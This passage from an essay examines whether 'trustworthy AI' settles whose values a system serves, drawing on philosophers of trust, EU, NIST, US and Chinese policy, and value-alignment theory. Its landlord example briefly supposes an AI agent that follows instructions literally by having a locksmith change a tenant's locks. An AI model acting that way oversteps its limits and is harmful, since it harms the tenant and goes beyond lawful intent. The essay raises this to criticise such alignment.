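Hardin's own theory of trust supports this reply. He thought people are trustworthy to someone when their own interests include, or "encapsulate", that person's. Eugenia Stamboliev of the University of Vienna applies the idea to AI in a talk described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *A democratic view on trustworthy AI*. She asks whose interests AI systems take into account, and whether everybody can equally bear the risk of trusting AI, however reliable it is. She considers accuracy, robustness, safety and lawfulness necessary but not enough from a democratic point of view.

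Asking "trustworthy for whom?" does expose the conflict in the benefits office. The office trusts the software to find ineligible claims, which setting 1 does better, while honest claimants would want to trust it to leave them alone, which setting 2 does better. But a defender of the trust framing still has to say whose trust matters more. Requiring the software to deserve everybody's trust doesn't help, because somebody must still choose *w*, and neither setting can satisfy both an official who wants to find every ineligible claim and a claimant who wants no risk of a needless investigation.

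The trust framing partly succeeds here, since it only had to raise the question of whose values a system serves, not answer it. It would fully succeed if people who assess trustworthiness regularly asked for whom a system is trustworthy, and there is some evidence about whether they do.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, the 2025 review of work from two AI ethics conferences (AIES and FAccT), began with 241 items that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 papers that engaged with the concept. The people doing the trusting were users of a particular system in 20 of these papers, citizens in 12, and developers, designers, practitioners or public administrators in the other 11. So researchers look beyond the user fairly often, but the review found that they had largely not examined who defines the criteria for trustworthiness, whose harms count as significant, or how inequalities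 of power affect trust.

The values that researchers hoped AI would promote support the same conclusion. The most common were transparency (26 papers), fairness (19) and accountability (12). The review criticises this as a preoccupation with technical attributes at the expense of matters such as social justice. Transparency alone might not be enough, because the benefits office could publish the whole table of errors and still give claimants no say over *w*.

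To make "for whom?" a routine question, the review also recommends that developers document whose definition of a "qualified candidate" their hiring software contains. Employers may want the software to work quickly and find people who fit the company's culture, while applicants care more about fairness and learning why they were rejected. For programs that help courts estimate the risk of reoffending, developers would document whose idea of "public safety" the program contains. A welfare office could similarly publish *w* and name whoever chose it.

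These findings can't show that the word "trustworthiness" causes researchers to neglect power. The review had no comparison group of papers about alignment or accountability, whose authors may neglect power just as much. Researchers who do write about power may also avoid the word, in which case the search would have missed their papers. The findings do show that experts can study trustworthiness at length without asking who set the criteria, as the argument predicts.

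Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), who work at George Washington University, offer an explanation in *The epistemologies of trust*. They drew on a discussion among the heads of institutes from different disciplines. In their view, people have failed to agree on a definition of "trustworthy AI" because they hold four different worldviews:

- The technocratic view treats trust as a matter of measurement.
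- The relational view treats it as a matter of agency and of a social contract.
- The critical view sets trust against power.
- The pragmatic view treats it as a matter of everyday verification.

They call trust a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that several groups share but interpret differently. They recommend a pluralistic approach that acknowledges the contradictions between the four views.

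If they are right, a single definition might not give Sutrop what she wants. The vagueness of "trustworthy AI" may allow people who disagree to sign the same document. But it also means that an engineer who measures error rates and a campaigner who asks who profits can both say they are working on trustworthy AI, without the engineer ever having to consider the campaigner's question. Power is central to only one of the four views, so people can use the term competently without thinking about power. A discussion at one university shows that all four views are available, but not how common each one is.

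Even the relational view can miss affected people. According to the university's Elliott School, co-author Alexa Alice Joubin argues that trust is a dynamic between the user and AI applications rather than a simple property of a machine. This idea of trust is more social than the engineer's, but it still begins with the user, and the users in the benefits office are its staff.

### Baier's test for exploitative trust

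Philosophers of trust have their own way of recognising exploitative relationships. Baier thought philosophers had been too ready to assume that trust is good, and in 1986 she proposed a moral test for it.

In Baier's formula, which differs slightly from Hardin's, A trusts B with some valued thing, C, and B has limited discretion about how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well, because the parents entrusted her with the child, not the decoration. This version makes it easier to see the claimants as trustors, because they have entrusted something valuable, their income, to the office.

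Baier explains her test with an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the children's care to his wife. He may be counting on her fear of poverty to keep her obedient, or she may be disregarding his wishes and counting on him not to notice. Such a marriage may last for years, and it may be sensible for both to carry on, given what each stands to lose. Baier still thinks something in it is rotten. She asks what would happen if each of them learned what the other was relying on. Fear and gullibility tend to weaken when people discover that somebody is taking advantage of them, while love, concern for a common good and professional pride do not, and may even grow stronger. On this test, a relationship of trust is morally decent if it could survive both people knowing what the other relies on.

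Software has no fear or pride, so the test has to apply to the people around it. Suppose the welfare office relies on claimants not knowing that it gave their losses no weight, or on their being too frightened to appeal. If they found out, many would appeal, and some would stop cooperating. The relationship fails the test because the office has treated the claimants badly. An assessor who asked only whether the software deserved the office's trust could miss this.

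This is a strong reply to the claim that talk of trust always leaves out affected people. It also counts against policies that treat more trust in AI as good in itself. Baier thinks betraying a corrupt trust can be praiseworthy, and that people with little power cannot ignore the virtues of "watchful distrust".

Baier points out some of the test's limits herself. It examines only two parties at a time, which she calls a defect because every relationship of trust depends on others. The office's relationship with the software company might pass easily. The office relies on the programmers' professional pride, the company relies on the managers' wish to run a good service, and neither would mind if the other knew. The test leaves out the claimants unless somebody also applies it to their relationship with the office.

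Baier also accepts that some decent relationships depend on fear or ignorance. Fear of punishment is part of why people can trust one another not to commit crimes openly, and citizens can reasonably trust security officers who keep secrets from them. The welfare office has a similar excuse for secrecy, since dishonest claimants could use a full description of the software to avoid investigation. But that excuse justifies withholding only the details that would help someone cheat. The office could publish the value of *w* without revealing what makes the software flag a claim.

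The test is least helpful to people who have no choice. Baier observes that people in an unjust system often have to leave what they value exposed, acting as if they trusted the powerful while rightly distrusting them. Stamboliev, in *Trustworthiness of AI* (2026), points out that some citizens are too vulnerable to refuse AI that discriminates against them. Claimants who need the money for food will hand over their bank statements whatever they think of the software. Baier's test examines trust, so it doesn't help these claimants, who don't trust the office but need protection more than most.

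A defender of the trust framing could ask instead whether the office deserves the claimants' trust, since an office can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts it. That is a better question, but answering it requires deciding what the office owes the claimants, including how much weight it should give to their losses, and the concept of trust does not settle that.

### Writing values into the definition

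Defenders can reply more directly by denying that a system is trustworthy just because it does its deployer's task dependably. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. They think the debate over whether people can trust AI has reached a stalemate because each side starts from its preferred theory of trust, so they first ask what advantage the term "trustworthy AI" should bring. Because technical robustness is only one of seven requirements in the European guidelines, they conclude that the term should cover the things people want from AI besides performance.

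They illustrate this with programs that detect skin cancer from images. In tests, such programs have matched and often outperformed physicians, but some work much less well on dark skin because developers trained and tested them on images of too few dark-skinned patients. The programs are also so opaque that it may be hard to say who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Designers make further choices about values when they label the training data or decide, for example, to record gender as one of two categories. On this proposal, a trustworthy program must be reliable and also meet ethical demands such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy.

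Critics may say that these demands have nothing to do with trust. Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust in people and trust in AI are different but share a core. Both require reliability and something more, and both matter because the trustor is vulnerable and needs some guarantee. They imagine somebody climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose gives the climber an imperfect guarantee. They think built-in values and human oversight can provide such a guarantee for AI.

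If policymakers accept this definition, the argument against the framing no longer works, because software that disregarded the claimants' losses would not be trustworthy even if the office was pleased with it. This is probably the most useful reply in practice, since it gives the claimants' lawyers a requirement to cite.

But the protection now comes from the list of requirements, not from the idea of trust, so Sutrop's complaint about the choice of values applies again. An office could defend either setting as preventing harm, because setting 1 puts more honest claimants through an investigation, while setting 2 lets more money go to people who aren't entitled to it and may leave less for those who are. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that designers often have to trade accuracy against explainability, but a definition that includes both doesn't specify how much of one is worth giving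 up for the other.

The ladder is also a poor model for many uses of AI. The climber both trusts the ladder and may fall, but the person who trusts an AI system is often not the one who needs the guarantee. Zanotti and colleagues mention COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A judge may rely on its score, but if the program overestimates the risk, the defendant may get a harsher sentence. A fairness requirement can still protect the defendant, but the reason for it is that unfair sentences are wrong, not that the judge is vulnerable.

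### Would it be better to talk about values?

If most of the meaning comes from the named values, it may be clearer to talk about them directly. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend this in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics* (2025). They criticise the word "ethical", not "trustworthy", but both words can mislead by letting people praise a whole system without mentioning the choices that went into it.

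Their argument concerns benchmarks, which combine a set of test data with a method of scoring. Developers use benchmarks to compare how well models translate or recognise images, and some researchers have wanted to use them to compare how ethical models are. One possible source of data is the Moral Machine, an online game whose players decide whom a self-driving car should spare when an accident is unavoidable, such as passengers or pedestrians, or young people or old. A company could score its car against the players' answers and advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's.

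LaCroix and Luccioni object that this score would measure only agreement with the players, which cannot show what a car ought to do. Philosophers also use such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so the dilemmas aren't meant to have correct answers. A real ethics benchmark would need moral facts, and philosophers disagree about whether any exist. Even if moral facts exist, no set of test data could include every unusual situation a car will meet. A high score could also lead people to trust the car without good reason.

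They conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible, but their reasons don't support a claim that strong. Unusual situations are a problem for every kind of test, and they make a test incomplete but not worthless. A developer can also check whether a model refuses to help a poisoner without taking a view on moral facts, as long as the developer presents the test as a check on whether the model follows a rule the developer chose.

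LaCroix and Luccioni could welcome that condition, since they want people to say whose standards they are using. They think that values, unlike ethics, are plainly relative to somebody, so anyone who talks about a system's values has to say which values they mean and whose. Some philosophers would deny that all values are relative, but they could still accept the practical advice, because people who believe in objective values disagree about what those values are and need to know which ones a designer used.

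Agreeing on a moral theory would not settle whose values a system serves. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that even if everyone agreed with utilitarians that the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being, or "utility", designers would still have to ask "utility for whom?" The welfare office has this problem. Setting 1 has the smallest total if the office counts its staff's time but not the claimants' losses, but setting 2 may have the smallest total if it counts both.

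Values can also enter AI research without anyone announcing them. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a study by Birhane and colleagues of 100 highly cited machine learning papers. Performance was a value in 87% of the papers, but researchers rarely stated their values explicitly. Authors with ties to companies wrote 79% of the papers. These findings are a good reason to ask whose values the research reflects, though they don't prove that commercial interests distorted it.

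Replacing "trustworthy" with "aligned" will not be enough to show whose values a system serves, though. Sutrop objects to both "trustworthy AI" and "ethically aligned AI" because the phrases ignore real disagreements about ethical values. "Aligned" has a small advantage because it prompts people to ask "with what?" But a company can call its model "aligned" without answering that question, just as it can call its model "trustworthy" without saying for whom.

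Sutrop suggests it might be better to focus on accountability and on whether the institutions that design and govern AI are trustworthy. In the benefits office, that would mean finding out who set *w* at 1 and whether the claimants can make that person defend the figure.

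## What values have governments put under the word "trustworthy"?

Philosophers can leave open which values trustworthy AI should serve, but a government that publishes a policy on it has to list what such AI must do. These lists are a good test of Sutrop's complaint. If the idea of trust determined whose values count, governments that adopted the word should have listed much the same values; otherwise, each could have chosen its own.

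### The European list

The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019 decided that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. By "ethical" it meant four principles. AI should respect human autonomy, prevent harm, be fair and work in ways that people can understand. The group turned these into seven requirements, which the European Commission summarises:

- Human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and stay in charge
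- Technical robustness and safety, including a fallback plan for when something goes wrong
- Privacy and good management of data
- Transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with a machine
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- Societal and environmental well-being, including that of future generations
- Accountability, including audits and redress

The group knew that its principles could conflict, so it asked developers to weigh them against each other and document the result. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) describes how the group also treated some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so that nobody may trade them for other benefits. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the group wrote, work on the system "should not proceed in that form".

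The welfare office could follow the documentation rule by recording that it set *w*, the weight given to a wrongful investigation, at 1 and giving a plausible reason. The guidelines therefore partly answer Sutrop, but they leave such decisions to whoever builds or uses the system.

### The missing red lines

Metzinger, who had helped to write the guidelines, thought that some uses of AI should not be open to trade-offs. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document. The final version uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

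Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association of 65 large companies, had made sure that the term disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

The group's membership makes this believable. Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He counted only four philosophers among the 52. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry members, half the group, because they included some members who worked for lobby associations.

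But these accounts come from people who lost an argument. So does *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* by Haggstrom (2019), who worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out. Industry also wasn't responsible for every deletion. The group removed a section on long-term risks, such as machines that develop their own consciousness, after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw.

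Metzinger also went slightly too far in saying that no non-negotiable principles remained, since the guidelines still treat human dignity as absolute. But they did lose a list of forbidden uses, which is serious because a company can easily agree that dignity is absolute and then deny that its own face recognition software violates it.

Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This charge is hard to prove because it depends on what the organisers intended. There was certainly a delay, though. The expert group also had to recommend laws, and it stopped discussing them in November 2018 because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late.

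The debate did not replace regulation, however. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act deals with most of the uses that Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out:

| Proposed red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Exempts AI used only for military purposes |
| Scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages |
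| Automated identification by face recognition | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| AI that operates in disguise | Requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |

Metzinger got roughly what he wanted on scoring, partial rules on face recognition and disguise, and nothing on weapons. Nobody can say whether the law would have come sooner or been stricter if the Commission had skipped the ethics guidelines. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group, saw the guidelines as an early stage of the work. The subtitle of Smuha (2019), *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes that work as "a continuous journey" towards a suitable way of governing AI.

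In the article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

### The AI Act and acceptable risk

One purpose of the AI Act, under Article 1, is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but the Act doesn't define "trustworthy". Its preamble mentions the expert group's seven requirements only as non-binding principles, so the word's legal meaning has to come from the duties in the rest of the text.

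Laux and colleagues argue that those duties amount to the much narrower idea that AI is trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, which sorted AI systems by risk and banned practices whose risks were unacceptable. High-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or public benefits, had to pass an assessment before going on sale, and any remaining risks had to be "acceptable". The assessment's stated purpose was to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

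Under the proposal, the developer would usually decide which risks are acceptable. Many developers could either check their own systems or pay an outside body to do it. The Commission's reason was that developers know their systems best. They may well know best how often a system will make a mistake, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much a mistake should matter when it harms someone else.

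People also disagree about which mistakes are acceptable. Laux and colleagues cite research by Kennedy and colleagues on software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Respondents thought it worse for the software to miss someone who would reoffend than to flag someone who would not. Many systems of criminal law are based on the opposite priority, that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. So asking the public instead of the developer would not produce a neutral answer, though it would make the disagreement visible.

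Laux and colleagues also noticed that the proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for the people an AI system makes decisions about. They object to calling a complex system trustworthy before it goes on the market, because they think an organisation has to keep earning trustworthiness through repeated checks and explanations.

The final Act addresses only some of this. Legislators gave affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and required public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system might affect fundamental rights before using it. But they left the central test almost unchanged: the developer must reduce the risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", a phrase that leaves out who judges. For most high-risk uses, the developer still assesses its own system. The amendments the Commission proposed in November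 2025 would mainly delay deadlines and reduce paperwork, not change this test or the stated aim of trustworthy AI.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024) gives a more favourable reading. Most people can't inspect an AI system themselves, so they need some sign that it is trustworthy. High-risk systems carry the CE mark, which Europeans already know from toys and electrical goods, and officials supervise the process behind it. This division of labour makes sense because most people don't want to test products themselves before buying them.

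However, buyers who see the mark on a kettle can be fairly sure that the manufacturer considered the risks to people like them, because a faulty kettle could electrocute them. The buyer of welfare software is the welfare office, and the mark alone would not show how much weight anyone gave to claimants' losses.

The final Act regulates products and describes the result as trustworthy, but it may be less concerned with trust than its vocabulary suggests. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust, whether between people or in institutions. In 2020, the Commission had named lack of trust as a main reason people were slow to take up AI.

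### American neutrality

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement standards, published its own list in 2023 as part of its AI Risk Management Framework. It describes trustworthy AI as:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

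NIST's list is close to the European one. The main omission is a separate requirement for the well-being of society and the environment, although the framework discusses harm to both elsewhere.

NIST was also more open than the European legislators about what it had left undecided. Its voluntary framework doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and it leaves the exact thresholds for each characteristic to human judgement. A welfare office using the framework would know that it had to choose its own *w*.

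In *The Legal Life of Trust*, María Angel of Yale's Information Society Project finds the same weakness in the European and American documents. Angel argues that earlier debates about privacy and online platforms were about whether companies deserved trust, whereas policymakers now ask whether the AI system does. Auditors can test a system more easily than a company's motives, so this change makes trustworthiness easier to standardise. But it also draws attention away from AI companies' power and the people vulnerable to it. A company's system could pass every technical test while the company dominated its market or manipulated citizens.

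The European group and NIST both gave some attention to institutions, since both included accountability. Angel's point applies best to the assessment itself, which usually tests the software.

In 2025 the American government changed what it wanted from AI without abandoning the earlier vocabulary. President Trump had signed an order in 2020 on the use of "trustworthy" AI by federal agencies, and its first principle was that such AI should respect "our Nation's values". In July 2025 he signed another, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which describes itself as building on the first. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles":

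- Truth-seeking: a model should put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order criticizes an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, because its developers had tried to make its pictures more diverse. Most people would agree that this was a mistake. But the order also names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as the main ideology to keep out, and associates it with ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

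NIST's earlier framework, by contrast, treats fairness as a matter of equality and equity, and lists systemic bias among the kinds that developers need to manage. If a developer adjusts an image generator so that its pictures of engineers include some women, this could count as managing a harmful bias under NIST's framework and as introducing one under the order. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in the same month as the order, recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework.

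The order also calls this ideology an "existential threat to reliable AI". Ryan recommended "reliable" as a more modest word than "trustworthy", but it is just as open to dispute, because people who disagree about what a model should output will also disagree about whether the model is reliable.

In December 2025, the government's budget office issued a memorandum on how agencies should apply the order, with "Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The office told agencies to ask suppliers for fairly ordinary documents, such as a description of the model and a policy on acceptable use. Agencies must also make sure that users can report answers that break the two principles. Regulators who cared about completely different values could have asked for the same documents.

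### Chinese control

In China, an expert committee set up by the science ministry published ethical norms for AI in September 2021. One of the six basic norms is to ensure that AI is "controllable and trustworthy". The explanation is about human control, meaning that people should be free to accept or refuse an AI service, to stop dealing with it at any time and to shut the system down. The other five cover human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, responsibility, and education in ethics.

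A European reader would object to little on the list apart from the education. The list even gives people a right to refuse the software, which Europeans might envy because a claimant in the hypothetical welfare office has no way to do so.

China's content rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer it to the Chinese public to uphold the "core socialist values". Models must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. The same article also forbids discrimination and calls for accurate and reliable content.

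A technical document from 2024 made the rules testable. Companies had to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. They also had to prepare at least 500 questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, and it could refuse no more than 5%. Outsiders can check these figures more easily than almost anything in the European guidelines, but a requirement can be precise without being good for the people it affects.

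Chinese officials have since linked trustworthiness more closely to control. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, includes a principle that pairs trustworthy use with preventing a loss of control.

Side by side, the documents agree on a good deal and differ most where politics comes in:

| | European guidelines (2019) | NIST (2023) | American order (2025) | Chinese norms and rules (2021–2023) |
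|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Robust and safe | Valid, reliable, safe and secure | Truthful and accurate | Controllable, accurate and reliable |
| Fairness | Diversity and non-discrimination | Harmful bias managed | No built-in partisan or ideological judgements | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Political values | Fundamental rights and democracy | Largely left to the organisation | Ideological neutrality, with diversity policies singled out | Core socialist values |

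The differences are larger than this table shows, because governments also use the same words for different things. China's twelve core socialist values include democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would suit Chinese regulators, but an American agency could hardly call it truth-seeking, and many Europeans would say it violated freedom of expression.

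### Trust as "a type of gold"

The governments also hoped to gain from the public's trust. Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, studied more than 100 publications on AI and society, including 29 government strategies and white papers, and argue that these texts increasingly treat trust as a commodity. Machine learning needs a lot of data, and people who trust a service are more willing to use it and so supply that data.

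Krüger and Wilson's most striking example comes from the Nordic Council of Ministers, which described trust as "a type of gold" for the Nordic countries. In its strategy, Norway hoped that trustworthy AI would be an advantage in global competition, and another Nordic report called trust a "lubricant". Krüger and Wilson object that trust used to be a reward for good government, but these documents treat it as a raw material to extract. A government that thinks this way may look for ways to increase trust before it checks whether the systems deserve it.

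The European Commission's expert group had similar hopes. Its December 2018 *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* used the phrase "a unique brand of AI". Metzinger said at the time that the guidelines used ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. But in a 2021 interview with the German higher-education magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, he called the basic European idea exactly right. He said Europe would often lose to Silicon Valley and China on technology, so AI that people could trust on ethical grounds might become its selling point.

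Those two opinions are compatible. Wanting to profit from trust is harmless if the only way to get it is to deserve it. In its strategy, which Krüger and Wilson also criticise, the German government hoped that strict data protection would win people's trust and so help German companies. Citizens get that protection whether or not the companies benefit. The danger is greater when a government can raise trust more easily than it can improve its systems. Laux and colleagues give the example of a human supervisor whose presence reassures the public but who has little or no effect on the decisions.

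Krüger and Wilson acknowledge that they chose their sample selectively, so their sample can't show how common this attitude is. They also studied how people write about trust, not what governments went on to do. Denmark might talk about trust as an economic asset and still regulate AI carefully.

### What the shared word made possible

Defenders of the word "trustworthy" can say that its looseness has been useful. Governments with different values would never have agreed on a full account of good AI, but they could agree that developers should test, document and answer for their systems. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* finds an emerging consensus on principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight, and reports that the European Union, the OECD and the United Kingdom emphasise similar core values.

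Those are all democracies or organisations of mostly democratic countries, but the agreement extended beyond them. In June 2019 the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the European Union, endorsed principles for "trustworthy AI" taken from the OECD's recommendation. China accepted a text under which those who build and run AI should respect human rights and democratic values, probably because the text was not binding and every government could interpret those values for itself.

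An agreement like this is useful because records that one regulator requires can help investigators elsewhere, and a company that has learned to test its models for one government can do it for another at lower cost. But the word "trustworthy" may have contributed little to the agreement. Regulators also require tests and documents for medicines and cars, without any theory of trust, and they might have done the same for AI under another name.

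The comparison supports Sutrop's main point. Governments that accepted the word "trustworthy", or built on it, attached values to it that partly contradict each other, so the concept of trust did not determine the values in these documents. This does not show that trustworthiness is a worse framing than its rivals, since a government could define "aligned AI" or "accountable AI" just as freely. Official texts also show what governments wanted to be seen to value, which may not be what their officials enforce.

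An agreement on testing also doesn't settle what the tests are for. The Chinese procedure uses two sets of 500 questions. If a laboratory moved the questions about forbidden political subjects from the first set to the second, the same procedure would check whether a model was willing to answer them.

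## Does value alignment settle whose values count?

Someone has to decide which questions go into a test like that and which answers pass. People who work on value alignment treat this decision as part of their subject. An assessor can call software trustworthy without mentioning anyone's values, but a developer who claims to have aligned it should be able to say whose values it follows.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the claim also leaves open what kind of thing the developer is aiming at. Sutrop explains in *Challenges of Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* (2020) that Gabriel treats "value" as a placeholder. He lists six things it could stand for: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values in the moral sense.

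### One request, six targets

Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent, "Get the tenant in flat 4 out by the end of the month." The tenant has a small child, lost her job in the autumn and owes two months' rent. What the agent does will depend on its target:

| Target | What the agent considers | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The landlord's literal words | Have a locksmith change the locks while the tenant is out |
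| Expressed intentions | What he meant, which was an empty flat that he can lawfully let again | Prepare an eviction notice |
| Revealed preferences | His past behaviour: he has threatened four tenants with eviction and let each of them stay after a late payment | Send a stern reminder about the rent |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and knew that finding a new tenant would cost more than the missing rent | Offer the tenant a repayment plan |
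| Interests | What is best for him, given that worrying about the flat is making him ill | Suggest that he sell it |
| Values | What the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | Help the tenant apply for emergency support, or carry out the eviction, depending on whose morality it follows |

A developer could truthfully call all six of these agents aligned.

Gabriel finds a fault in every target for alignment except moral values, which have difficulties of their own. Following instructions literally is dangerous because people can ask for something without foreseeing the consequences, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Following people's intentions is safer, but people sometimes intend cruel or foolish things.

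Behaviour is poor evidence of what people want, because many different aims can explain the same behaviour. The landlord may have let the four tenants stay because he preferred the money, couldn't afford a lawyer, or only enjoyed frightening them. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. A tenant who has never lived anywhere dry may not complain about damp, and an agent that served her preferences would conclude that she didn't mind it.

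Better information doesn't make anyone kind, since a rational and well-informed man could still want a family to be homeless. An action also isn't right just because it is in someone's interest. Theft, for example, can be in the thief's interest.

Most of the targets in the table concern the landlord. With those targets, the agent considers the tenant only if the landlord cares about her or the law protects her. A designer could include her by aligning the agent with everyone's preferences or interests, not just his. But the agent would then have to weigh her home against his rent, and somebody would have to specify how. An agent aligned with moral values can consider her directly, but only after somebody has chosen the values.

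### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel thinks philosophers shouldn't try to settle whose values count by finding out which moral theory is true. Every leading theory has consequences that most people find hard to accept. Even someone who found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everybody else, because, as John Rawls argued, reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building one theory into powerful machines would impose it on everyone who rejects it.

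Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways of finding them:

- Start from what people already agree on, even if they have different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found ways to justify them.
- Ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel expects them to want AI that is safe and under human control, and perhaps AI that benefits the worst-off most.
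- Combine people's actual opinions, for example by voting.

The hypothetical welfare office has to choose *w*, the weight its software gives to investigating an honest claimant. Human rights would rule out selecting people by religion, but they wouldn't determine whether *w* should be 2 or 4.

The veil of ignorance gives more guidance. People who might turn out to be honest claimants would not let the office count only its own staff's time, so they would probably reject a *w* of 1. But they might still disagree about the right figure, because some would want the lowest average loss and others would want to protect whoever ends up worst off.

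In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet discovered a problem with voting. Suppose the office asks three groups of equal size to rank three options: setting 1, which catches more ineligible claimants; setting 2, which troubles fewer honest ones; and no software, which leaves caseworkers to follow their hunches.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | No software |
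| Claimants | Setting 2 | No software | Setting 1 |
| Caseworkers | No software | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |

Taxpayers and caseworkers prefer setting 1 to setting 2. Taxpayers and claimants prefer setting 2 to no software. Claimants and caseworkers prefer no software to setting 1. Whichever option the office picks, two-thirds of the voters prefer a particular alternative.

The office could hold two rounds, but whoever chooses the order would decide the result. If the two settings compete first, setting 1 wins and then loses to using no software. If setting 2 competes first against using no software, it wins and then loses to setting 1. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions in every case.

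Gabriel still thinks voting can give a decision legitimacy, because people who have endorsed a rule have a reason to accept it that they wouldn't have if an expert had merely told them it was justified. But somebody has to choose the voters and the voting method first, and people can disagree about those choices too.

### Agreeing on what is wrong

Sutrop doubts that people will ever agree on what they really want, but she thinks they may agree on what they don't want to happen, and that value alignment should start there.

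Sutrop criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who now writes about "preferences" instead of human "values". Machines are supposed to learn these preferences from people's behaviour. Sutrop imagines a car maker asking customers what they would like. Some might want a self-driving car that ignores traffic lights to get them home faster. She asks how a machine whose only job is to satisfy preferences could avoid satisfying immoral ones.

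Russell has a partial answer, since his machines are supposed to consider everybody's preferences, including pedestrians' preference not to be hit. But this makes pedestrians' safety depend on how everyone's preferences add up. A car that served enough impatient drivers might be justified in running red lights, and most people would say that the drivers' impatience should not count against a pedestrian's life at all.

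Sutrop is a pluralist, which she distinguishes from being a relativist, someone who thinks that what is right depends on the culture. Pluralists think that some moral questions have several acceptable answers, but that other answers are wrong everywhere. Sutrop borrows the philosopher John Kekes's distinction between primary values, which everyone needs for a good life because of human nature, and secondary values, which vary with tradition. Societies can organise family life in many ways, for example, but local custom cannot justify slavery.

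This is a sensible way to draw up a list of prohibitions. It is less useful for the welfare office, because hardly anyone would call either setting plainly wrong. Agreement on a prohibition may also hide disagreement about what it covers. Kekes points out that people everywhere think killing is evil but differ over which killings count as murder.

Sutrop also wants machines to be able to deliberate morally, so that they can recognise when a principle applies. She thinks this would require them to be moral agents, with self-awareness and a motive to act well. That would be a very demanding condition for a safe product. A developer can train a model to refuse to run a red light without settling whether it has motives. People would also still have to judge whether the model deliberated well.

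### Objectives, information and principals

Suppose people did agree on the right values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system could still be misaligned. He starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when one person acts on another's behalf. A company's owners, for example, depend on managers who may have different aims or know things that the owners don't. LaCroix finds three sources of misalignment in AI:

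- Objectives: developers give the system a measurable goal that only approximates what they want.
- Information: people can't observe, understand or verify what the system does.
- Principals: the people whom the system should serve want different things.
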